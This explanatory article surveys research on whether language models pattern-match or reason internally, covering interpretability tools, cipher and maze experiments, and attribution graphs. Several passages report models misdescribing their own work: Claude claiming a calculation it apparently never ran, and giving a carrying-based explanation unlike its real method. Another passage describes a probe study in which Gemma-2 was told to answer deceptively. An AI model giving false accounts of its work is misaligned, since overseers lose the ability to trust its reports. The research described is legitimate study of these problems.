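# Pattern matching and structured reasoning in language models, and what happens to them under pressure

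## What pattern matching, structured reasoning and pressure mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. In 2026, the strongest models solve open problems in research mathematics yet get a well-known riddle wrong after someone changes a detail. One explanation is pattern matching, in which the model matches its input to similar text in its training data and produces the kind of answer that went with that text. A rival explanation is structured reasoning, in which the model computes intermediate results and derives its answer from them. Both can produce the same output, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the models work and of the tools researchers use to look inside them.

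### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it predicts the next token across a huge amount of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the errors. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out that we can learn little from this training objective about how a finished model meets it, which is what most of the dispute is about.

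Today's main language models are transformers, a design that passes text through a stack of layers. Each token first becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which at this stage takes no account of the neighbouring words. Each layer then does two things. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bank" shifts towards the river sense if "mud" and "fish" came before. Its other part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector is a running sum:

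$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, and the other terms are the outputs of the two parts of layer $k$. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each token position has one, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one of the more likely tokens. It then adds that token to the input and repeats the computation.

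A single pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps a model can carry out before it produces a token. A chain of thought, the working a model writes out before its answer, eases this limit because each written token feeds into the next pass. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces the technique to 2022, when people improved models' answers to simple logic and maths problems by including worked examples in the prompt or asking the model to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write a chain of thought without being prompted. A thinking mode is a setting in which a model writes a long chain of thought.

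The steps a model writes out do not necessarily record how it computed its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that such rationales can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. The extra tokens may sometimes help only by giving the model more room to compute. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of readable steps. A chain of thought is therefore weak evidence about how a model reached its answer until someone checks that the answer depends on it.

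### Reading a model's internal activity, and changing it

A model's behaviour alone does not show which method it uses. Two models with identical outputs can run quite different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal computation.

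Researchers usually study a model's internal activity in terms of features. A feature is a pattern of activity that they have matched to a concept, such as "Texas" or "rhymes with night". Single neurons make poor units of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Features tend to be directions in the space of possible activity, spread over many neurons, and researchers need a tool to separate them.

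One such tool is the transcoder, an auxiliary network that expresses part of a model's computation as a small number of readable features. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained a wider network, with few units active at once, to imitate an MLP. The transcoder takes the MLP's input $h_{\text{in}}$, computes feature activations $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}})$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and reconstructs the MLP's output as $W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}$. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the total activity in $z$, and the second penalty keeps most of $z$ near zero. Researchers can then label the few active features and trace how they affect one another.

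The result is an approximation, sometimes a loose one. According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, when a version of the tool that spans several layers replaced all the MLPs at once in an 18-layer test model, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half the prompts. Analysts add correction terms to close the gap on the particular prompt they are studying.

A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activity. A linear probe takes the activity vector $x$, computes $w \cdot x + b$ and classifies the property as present if the result is positive. Beckmann and Queloz describe linear probes applied to Othello-GPT, a small model whose only training data were move lists from the board game Othello. The probes recovered the state of all 64 squares from the model's activity with near-perfect accuracy, although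 the training data contained no boards.

A probe can read information from a model's activity that no later layer uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names this as a main limitation of the method. In the experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes for a linguistic property scored about equally well whether or not the model's task required that property.

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the model's internal activity and see whether the output changes (an intervention). They may remove a feature (ablation), add one (steering) or copy activity from another run (patching). If removing a feature damages a behaviour, the feature was necessary for it. If patching the feature into another run also produces the behaviour there, that is evidence that it is sufficient. When experimenters edited the Othello model's representation of a disc, the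 model produced moves that were legal only on the edited board. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar test on the company's model Claude, which was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas were active before Claude answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". If Claude had stored the question and its answer as one unit, there would have been no Texas step to replace.

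Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the difference between the information a probe can read from a model and the information the model uses. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, took a published probe for truth and broke the probe's direction into features. Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's decision flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many features were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. The largest figure is partly due to selection, since those features were chosen for their estimated influence on the answer. The 6 per cent figure is more informative because it suggests that the features that line up best with a probe may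 matter little to the output. When the team chose features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the features that ranked high for both still flipped more answers than the probe-only features, but the gap shrank to about 12 against 8.5 per cent.

The reverse mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, patching some middle-layer activity changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from that activity. If ablating part of a model doesn't change its output, the model may still use that part, because a second pathway may carry the same information. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the information is missing. In a toy case from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a model always gives the same answer, while one of its other scores determines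 exactly which answer is right.

### Three ways to answer 17 × 6

Pattern matching and structured reasoning lead to different predictions about how a model will behave. Pattern matching means producing an answer based on the input's resemblance to training examples, so irrelevant changes in wording or content can change the answer. If a model works this way, its accuracy should fall as questions become less like the training data. It should also wrongly give the familiar answer to a question that looks familiar but differs in one important detail.

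Structured reasoning means computing intermediate results, inside the model or in its written working, that cause the answer and work the same way when the content changes. If a model reasons this way, new names and numbers should not make it less accurate. Researchers should also be able to find the intermediate results, and changing one should change the answer accordingly. To test behaviour, testers often use a matched pair, which is two items with similar form and wording that differ in one detail, which changes the correct answer.

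Suppose three systems all answer "17 × 6" with 102. The first stores a list of questions and answers, and returns the answer to the listed question that looks most like the new one. Its list includes 17 × 6, which is the closest match to each of the questions below.

The second system uses heuristics, which are rules of limited scope that give the right answer on many inputs without carrying out the full procedure. To estimate 17 × 6, it multiplies the multiples of five on either side of 17, which are 15 and 20, by 6 to get 90 and 120, and takes the midpoint, 105. To find the last digit, it multiplies 7 by 6 and keeps the 2. It then returns 102, the number ending in 2 nearest to 105.

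The third system follows a procedure: it splits 17 into 10 and 7, computes 60 and 42, and adds them.

| Question | Correct answer | Stored answer | Heuristics | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 | 102 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| 18 × 6 | 108 | 102 | 108 | 108 |
| 16 × 6 | 96 | 102 | 106 | 96 |
| 217 × 46 | 9,982 | 102 | 10,002 | 9,982 |

The question 18 × 6 exposes the stored answer but not the heuristics. The heuristics fail on 16 × 6, giving a wrong answer with the right last digit and about the right size. A tester who tried only 17 × 7 and 18 × 9 would have concluded that the heuristic system could multiply. Changing an intermediate value also distinguishes the systems. Raising the 60 inside the procedure to 61 changes the answer to 103, while raising the heuristic system's 105 to 106 leaves the answer at 102. The list has no intermediate value to change.

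Correct answers to a finite set of questions can't rule out that a system is looking them up in a long enough list. The philosopher Ned Block made this point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds a conversation entirely by lookup. A wrong answer is also inconclusive, because a system that follows the right procedure can still give one if it makes a single addition error.

Real models do not fit neatly into the three columns. Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 without written working and found two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit, which combine to give 95. This resembles the heuristic system, but the approximate size and the last digit are real intermediate results that feed into the answer. When asked how it got 95, Claude produced an explanation based on carrying the 1, the method taught in schools.

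A single network can also hold a table and a procedure at once. Beckmann and Queloz recount an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. By then it was treating numbers as angles on a circle and adding the angles through identities such as $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$. At various points in training, the researchers ablated either this circuit or everything else to see how well each method worked alone. They found that the general method had formed before the jump in accuracy. The jump came when a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised examples, so for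 a while the network had a working procedure that didn't show up in its test scores. This network had one layer and a single task, which makes it much simpler than a commercial model.

### What "understands" can mean

Disputes over whether a model understands multiplication or Othello often confuse three claims. The weakest is that the model behaves correctly across variations of a question. A stronger claim is that its internal structure mirrors the subject, as the Othello model's activity mirrors the board. Beckmann and Queloz defend this second claim and look for such structure at the level of concepts, facts and general principles. The strongest is that the model grasps meaning, in the sense that its words are about something for the model itself.

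Behavioural tests provide evidence on the first claim and interpretability on the second, but neither settles the third. Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic's objection that a suitable classifier could find jet streams in the workings of a climate model, yet nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Part of their reply is that the Othello model's internal board causally affects which moves it chooses. This shows that the model uses the structure, but whether that amounts to grasping a meaning depends on one's theory of meaning. The third claim may matter least for reliability. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that the goal is a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning.

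### Pressure

Pressure is any condition that makes the usual route to an answer less dependable. The word describes the situation and doesn't imply that the model feels anything. A list, a pair of heuristics and a procedure can all score full marks on easy, familiar questions, but their scores differ under pressure. This matters to anyone who has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Good scores on ordinary questions support a claim about unusual ones only if the method that produced the scores also works on the unusual questions.

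There are five kinds:

- Unfamiliar content, as when the multiplication is in base nine.
- Greater length, as when two twenty-digit numbers replace 17 and 6.
- Misleading cues, as when the question comes with a note that the answer is probably 112.
- An insistent user, who replies to "102" three times over that this is wrong.
- A goal that the model cannot meet, as when someone asks for the cosine of a very large number and the model has no means of computing it.

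Anthropic tried the last of these on Claude. The model sometimes gave an answer and wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one when they traced its computation. Their method captures only a fraction of that computation, so the result strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that Claude hadn't run the calculation.

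## The case that language models mainly pattern-match

The simplest argument that language models mainly pattern-match is that a system trained to predict text should do best on common text, even in tasks such as decoding a cipher, where the right answer doesn't depend on how common anything is. Tom McCoy, a linguist at Yale, and his colleagues tested this idea in 2023 on the models then available. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University makes the related argument that the steps a model writes in a chain of thought can look like reasoning, and can raise its score, without meaning what they appear to mean. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks generalise well near their training examples and unreliably far from them.

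This view holds that a model's answers depend mostly on resemblance to training text, which can be true even if the model is not a lookup table.

### The argument from the training objective

Biologists often predict an animal's abilities by asking what problem it evolved to solve. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and must find them months later. They outperform scrub jays, a related species that relies less on stored seeds, on tests of spatial memory. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to language models. In training, these models mostly learn to predict the next word of internet text, so a model doing arithmetic is, in their phrase, a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems".

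Their more precise argument uses Bayes' rule. Given an input $x$, the model favours outputs $y$ for which this quantity is high:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Suppose $x$ is a coded message and $y$ a possible decoding. Only one sentence encodes to $x$, so $P(x \mid y)$ is zero for every other sentence, and $P(y)$, which measures how common a sentence is, should make no difference. But a trained network estimates $P(x \mid y)$ imperfectly and gives wrong decodings some probability, so $P(y)$ makes it favour ordinary-sounding text. This bias can appear even if the model doesn't compute the two terms separately.

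GPT-4 made errors of this kind. It decoded the hidden sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but has almost nothing to do with the message. On a cipher that GPT-4 handled fairly well, its accuracy was 51 per cent when the hidden sentence was a likely one and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words.

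By the same reasoning, common tasks should be easier than rare ones of equal complexity. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. One procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts, so a person who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 can also decode a shift of 2. McCoy and colleagues counted how often each shift appears in a large collection of web text. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. People use 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Every prompt to GPT-4 named the shift and included an example. The model decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50 per cent on the three common shifts and below 3 per cent on the other 22.

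GPT-4 showed the same gap on other pairs of tasks:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word from a list | First letter of each word | 76% | Second letter of each word | 3% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin (add "-ay") | 39% | Invented variant (add "-uv") | 13% |
| Apply a formula | $\frac{9}{5}x + 32$ (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | $\frac{7}{5}x + 31$ | 0% |
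| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

GPT-4's scores on sorting numbers suggest that reverse order is not simply harder than forward order, since it scored 82 per cent in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order. Those two orders are mentioned about equally often in web text, whereas alphabetical order is mentioned roughly 150 times as often as its reverse. Tokens hide individual letters, but this does not explain the difficulty with reverse alphabetical order either, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9 per cent of a list of 1,000 words correctly.

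GPT-4's accuracy did not follow frequency in one case. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. This may be because the web text doesn't closely match OpenAI's training data. The tests also used plain prompts that didn't ask the model to work step by step, because McCoy and colleagues were claiming only that rare cases are harder for language models, not impossible.

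### The same tests on a reasoning model

Reasoning models are a natural test of the argument because their developers train them to solve problems as well as to predict text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the earlier work with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Most of the performance gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. When forming acronyms, o1-preview scored 100 per cent using the first letter of each word and 99.9 per cent using the second, compared with 76 and 3 per cent for GPT-4.

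The gap returned on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview had to compare later letters, and it again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also produced far more hidden reasoning for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy was almost identical. Three of the five task pairs showed no such difference in length. Accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was, rising on shift ciphers from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely.

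These results weaken the strong form of the position. GPT-4 looked as if it had separate tricks for shifts of 1, 3 and 13. If a model writes out its working and then handles a rare shift about as well as a common one, at least when the hidden sentence is ordinary, it looks more like it is following a procedure. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that familiarity still affects how reliably the model carries out the procedure. McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. Each written step is generated text, so it could drift towards likely words, and a model weighing several lines of working could favour the one that ends in a plausible answer. They propose handing some steps to ordinary computer code, which has no such bias. Their figures date from September 2024, so 47 per cent is not a measure of how a model performs in 2026.

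### Small models trained on two rules

Frequency counts for commercial models are guesses, because developers don't publish their training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on a toy language made of short strings of capital letters. The language has two main operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. A typical problem gives a string and two operations, and the model must write the intermediate string before the answer. For APPL with F1 then F2, it should write NCCY and then CCYN.

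The researchers knew exactly what was in the models' training data, so they could control how each test differed from it. The models solved every problem that used combinations of operations from training. The researchers then trained a model on three of the four ordered pairs of operations and tested it on the fourth, F2 applied twice. The model wrote the correct intermediate string every time but gave the correct final answer only 0.01 per cent of the time.

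A second test produced the opposite result. A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was tested on F2 followed by F1. All its answers were right, but all its intermediate steps were wrong. It had applied the operations in the order used in training instead of the order in the question. Because both orders give the same result, scoring only the answers would not have revealed the error.

Changing the length of the strings was just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings scored zero on strings of two, three, five or six letters. For the five-letter string IGLLQ, one model gave the four-letter answer TYYV instead of TYYDV. The team found similar patterns in models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights. They also fine-tuned (trained further) two open models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the toy language. On an unseen combination, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5 per cent and Qwen3-14B scored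 0.01 per cent. When the team corrupted 5 per cent of the input by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens, the models' accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 32 and 10 per cent respectively.

Zhao and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ the average error in training, $B$ the largest possible error on one problem, $n$ the number of training examples, and $\Delta$ the distance between training and test data on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem adds little to the case, so the argument rests on the experiments. The theorem only gives an upper bound on error, which a perfect reasoner would also satisfy. Once $\Delta$ reaches one half, the bound is at least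 $B$ and no longer restricts the error.

Some of those experiments are weaker evidence than they look. If training contains only F1, no reasoner could work out what F2 means, so scores of zero are unsurprising. The held-out combination is the fair test, because the model had met F2 in both positions, and it still failed. Even so, models quickly learned a new combination when examples of it made up only about 0.015 per cent of further training data. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch, but a system that stored answers string by string couldn't learn a new combination from so few examples. The models seem to have learned reusable parts without learning to recombine them freely.

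Whether this carries over to frontier models is doubtful. Training on only two operations does little to teach a model that operations can be combined freely, whereas a commercial model has been trained on millions of varied combinations. The two fine-tuned models are better evidence, but each was trained for 24,000 steps on one narrow kind of problem, which may have caused the rigidity that the tests found.

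The team's example from a commercial model is also dated. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, the team described a Google Gemini model that correctly reasoned that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year. When The Decoder's reporter tried the question, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. One question put to three models proves little, but a contradiction that newer models avoid is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

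### Chains of thought that don't describe the problem

Kambhampati's group has questioned whether the written steps in a chain of thought help because they carry out a procedure. If they do, steps from a different problem should be useless. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) with mazes on a 30 by 30 grid, using a model of about 380 million weights that they trained from scratch.

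The written steps came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* repeatedly explores the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left, here the number of rows plus columns to the goal. The training text logged each cell as the algorithm added it to its list or finished with it. Such a log, unlike a chain of thought in English, has exact rules, so the team could write a program to check every line. One illegal move made the whole log invalid.

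Researchers trained three versions of a model on the same 500,000 mazes. The first was trained only on mazes and their solutions, and it solved 10.0 per cent of new mazes of the same type. The second was trained with the correct search log before each solution, and it solved 79.9 per cent. For the third, the researchers shuffled the logs so that each maze came with the log of a different maze. This version solved 83.3 per cent, although none of the logs it produced was valid for the maze it was solving. On one type of cave-like maze absent from training, the version trained on correct logs solved none, and the version trained on shuffled logs solved 11.7 per cent.

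A model's answers can also improve while its logs get worse. The team trained another model on cave-like mazes with correct logs, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, the method developers use for reasoning models. Its accuracy on that type of maze rose from 56 to 89 per cent, while the share of its solved mazes with a valid log fell from 81 to 43 per cent. In a separate experiment, shuffling a small fraction of the logs lowered accuracy, but shuffling nearly all of them restored it. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency in the written steps matters more than correctness.

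The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that readers should stop treating the tokens a model produces before its answer as a record of thinking. It criticises researchers for treating longer traces as a sign of greater effort. It also points out that commercial models often show users only a summary of the trace, which is even further removed from whatever the model computed.

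The maze results support that warning well, but they are weaker evidence that models mainly match patterns. There are far too many possible mazes for a model of this size to have stored them, so a model that solves 83 per cent of new ones must be computing the path somehow. If its written steps don't describe that computation, it must happen elsewhere, perhaps in the extra passes through the network that writing the steps allows.

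*State over Tokens* (2025) offers one way to think about the gap, by treating the written tokens as what carries a computation from one pass to the next. The tokens could do this even if reading them as plain English is misleading, much as a writer can use a private shorthand that makes no sense to anyone else. The shuffled logs may or may not have worked this way. One test would be to edit a log halfway through and check whether the path changes.

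A model that learned to write irrelevant steps also doesn't show that written steps never help produce the answer. The model trained on correct logs wrote valid ones for 97.7 per cent of the mazes it solved, and it may well have relied on them. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly consistent results after fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, an existing open model, so the effect isn't confined to networks trained from scratch. But in both cases, researchers deliberately trained the models to write the wrong steps.

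In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, presented at AAAI-26, Chen, Plaat and van Stein found some evidence against the view that language models mainly pattern-match. They gave grade-school maths problems to two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, which have 70 million and 2.8 billion weights, with and without three worked examples in the prompt. They broke each model's activity into features using sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct the same activity they take in. They then patched some features from the run with worked examples into the run without them. This made the correct answer more probable in the larger model but had no reliable benefit in the smaller one. Features in the larger model were also easier to label when the prompt contained worked examples.

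The labels improved by a statistically significant but tiny amount. A label's score measures how well it predicts when the feature is active, and the average rose from about zero to 0.056, which is still close to useless. Features chosen at random often helped more than the features that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the useful information is widely spread, but the result also makes it harder to say what the patch transferred. Since the two conditions differed in the prompt, the study mainly shows that a step-by-step prompt changes a model's internal activity in a helpful way. It didn't test whether one written step causes the next.

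### What the position predicts under pressure

If models mainly match patterns, their errors should depend on how unfamiliar a problem is, not how logically difficult it is. A short, easy problem in an unusual form should cause more trouble than a long, hard one in a familiar form. For example, a cipher that shifts letters by 12 should be harder to decode than one that uses the more common shift of 13. Under any kind of pressure, a model should become more likely to produce text that is common in similar-looking situations.

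This claim is hard to test because harder problems are usually also less familiar. Quanta Magazine describes a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on puzzles, but longer puzzles are both harder and rarer in training data, so a collapse on them fits either explanation. Testing the claim also requires a measure of familiarity that doesn't depend on the model's score. Reasoning models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Marcus and Ernest Davis themselves wrote that even successful mathematicians might list such a medal on their CVs for life. A defender of the claim can reply that olympiad problems resemble thousands of published ones. That may be true, but if every success counts as familiar and every failure as unfamiliar, no result could count against the claim. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't precisely measure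 how far a problem is from a commercial model's training data, because that data is secret.

Where researchers control the training data, they can run a cleaner test with easier problems from outside the training range, which are unfamiliar without being harder. The results so far conflict. In the toy language, models did as badly on strings shorter than those in training as on longer ones, as the pattern-matching view predicts. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes whose search logs ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8 per cent of new mazes in that range and 72.8 per cent of easier mazes with shorter logs, but only 16.2 per cent of the hardest mazes, whose logs were longer. Unfamiliarity alone would have hurt the model on both the easier and the harder mazes, but it did worse only on the harder ones.

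## The case that language models reason with internal structure

If a model solves new mazes while writing search logs for different mazes, it must be computing its paths somewhere other than in the text. Some researchers think capable language models often work like this, doing structured reasoning internally. They can point to problems that models have solved when there was no known answer to learn.

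This position allows for memorised answers and shortcuts, as long as they don't account for most of what a capable model does. Its best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers alter an intermediate result and predict the new answer. In an early example, researchers edited the internal representation of the board in Othello-GPT, a board-game model from 2023, which changed its moves.

### From Dallas to Austin

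*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the Dallas example. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, was asked to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It could have reached "Austin" in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training.

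To find out, the team drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features behind one answer, with arrows showing how each feature affects the others. They ran the prompt through a version of the model whose MLPs were replaced by a transcoder with 30 million features spanning all the layers. They kept the original model's attention patterns and added correction terms. Then they discarded the features and arrows that contributed little and grouped the remaining features under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

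In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features. Together, the "Texas" and "say a capital" features activated "say Austin". Alongside this two-step path, some of the influence on the answer took a shortcut that bypassed the "Texas" features.

The graph describes a version of the model with substitute parts, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

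For the swap to California, the team first ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features replaced "Texas". They then switched those features on in the Dallas sentence, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model is unlikely to have memorised that ending, because the completed sentence is false. A step that takes a state and returns its capital would produce this error.

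In the swaps that needed a stronger intervention, the new place was not a US state. The step that finds the capital may therefore be partly specialised to states.

The larger doubt is whether the Dallas example is typical. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes. On the other prompts, the model may use structure that the tools miss, or it may rely on many memorised associations with no clear steps. The Dallas result shows that a commercial model can reason in two internal steps, but not how often models do so.

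### The opposite of "small" in three languages

A computation that works the same way when the wording changes should also work the same way in another language. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and compared the three attribution graphs. In each graph, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and selected the right word for "large". Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified graphs, so the computations overlapped but were not identical.

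The team then changed each part separately:

- When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- When they replaced smallness with heat, it gave the opposite of "hot".
- When they replaced the language features, it gave the same answer in a different language.

The replacement features for synonyms and for heat came from English prompts, but they also worked on the French and Chinese ones. Resemblance to training sentences can't easily explain this, because the prompts in the three languages have almost no text in common. The synonym edit changed the answer only at about four times the normal activation, which is unnaturally strong. That threshold was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if they share the same mechanism.

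Across translated paragraphs on many topics, features in the middle layers overlapped most between languages, while those in the first and last layers were highly specific to each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese. Claude's internal representations still favour English. For example, the shared features for "large" often have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on the French or Chinese one.

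The features for opposites seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing where the model's attention goes, but attribution graphs take attention as given. The method therefore finds the inputs and output of this key step, but doesn't explain how the step works.

### Rules that work for any word

Each layer's attention part has many heads, which select earlier positions in the text and copy some information from them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that handle abstract rules. They gave models sequences of random word fragments, such as "iac, ilege, iac" and "ptest, yi, ptest", followed by the unfinished "ks, ixe". These examples follow the rule ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "ixe". Because the fragments are random, associations between them don't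 help. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, got 95 per cent right after two examples.

The team found that the model solves these problems in three stages. In the early layers, some heads compare the third item in each example with the earlier ones and label it by its role. The third item in "iac, ilege, iac" gets the label A because it matches the first. The label can stand for any fragment, like $x$ in algebra. In the middle layers, other heads use the labels from the finished examples to predict the label of the missing item. Heads in the later layers then look up which fragment has that label in the unfinished example and output it.

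To test whether heads really carry such labels, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same fragment ended each example but had a different role. They copied a head's output from one prompt into the other and calculated

$$s = \big(f(c^*)[y^*] - f(c^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c)[y^*] - f(c)[y]\big)$$

Here $f(c)[y]$ is the model's score for answer $y$ on the original prompt $c$, and $c^*$ is the same prompt after patching. The original correct answer is $y$, and $y^*$ is the answer the model should give if the patch has changed the label. A positive $s$ means that the patch moved the model towards $y^*$. Removing the heads with the highest scores quickly brought the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had that effect only when almost none were left.

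The same three stages appeared in models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, and in letter-string and verbal analogy problems. Four older GPT-2 models did poorly on the rule task and showed no robust evidence of the labelling heads.

The labels are not perfectly abstract, since the heads' outputs also contained some information about the specific fragments. But a classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of fragments still scored above 98 per cent on a completely different set, so at least part of the activity does not depend on content. Yang and colleagues leave open whether models carry out a symbolic procedure or only approximate one. An approximation would fit McCoy and colleagues' finding that models are more accurate on familiar content even when the procedure is the same.

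The heads that predict the missing label are nearly the same ones that produce function vectors. A function vector is a pattern of activity that represents the task, such as "give the opposite", shown in a set of examples. Yang and colleagues scored every head for both roles and found a correlation of 0.86 between the two scores.

In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed function-vector heads from 17 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights. The models had to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B, with words or symbols in place of the letters. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 highest-ranked heads, about 2.4 per cent of the total, cut accuracy on four-option questions from 71.5 per cent to below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Removing 800 cut it to zero. On average across the 17 models, removing the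 top 12.5 per cent of heads lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points more than removing the same number at random.

These numbers are weaker evidence of reasoning than they seem. The team had ranked the heads by how much they raised the probability of the correct answer, so removing the top ones was bound to lower the score. A system that matched stored patterns would also fail without some of its parts. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so a score of zero suggests that the removal damaged more than pattern recognition, perhaps including the ability to reply with one of the options.

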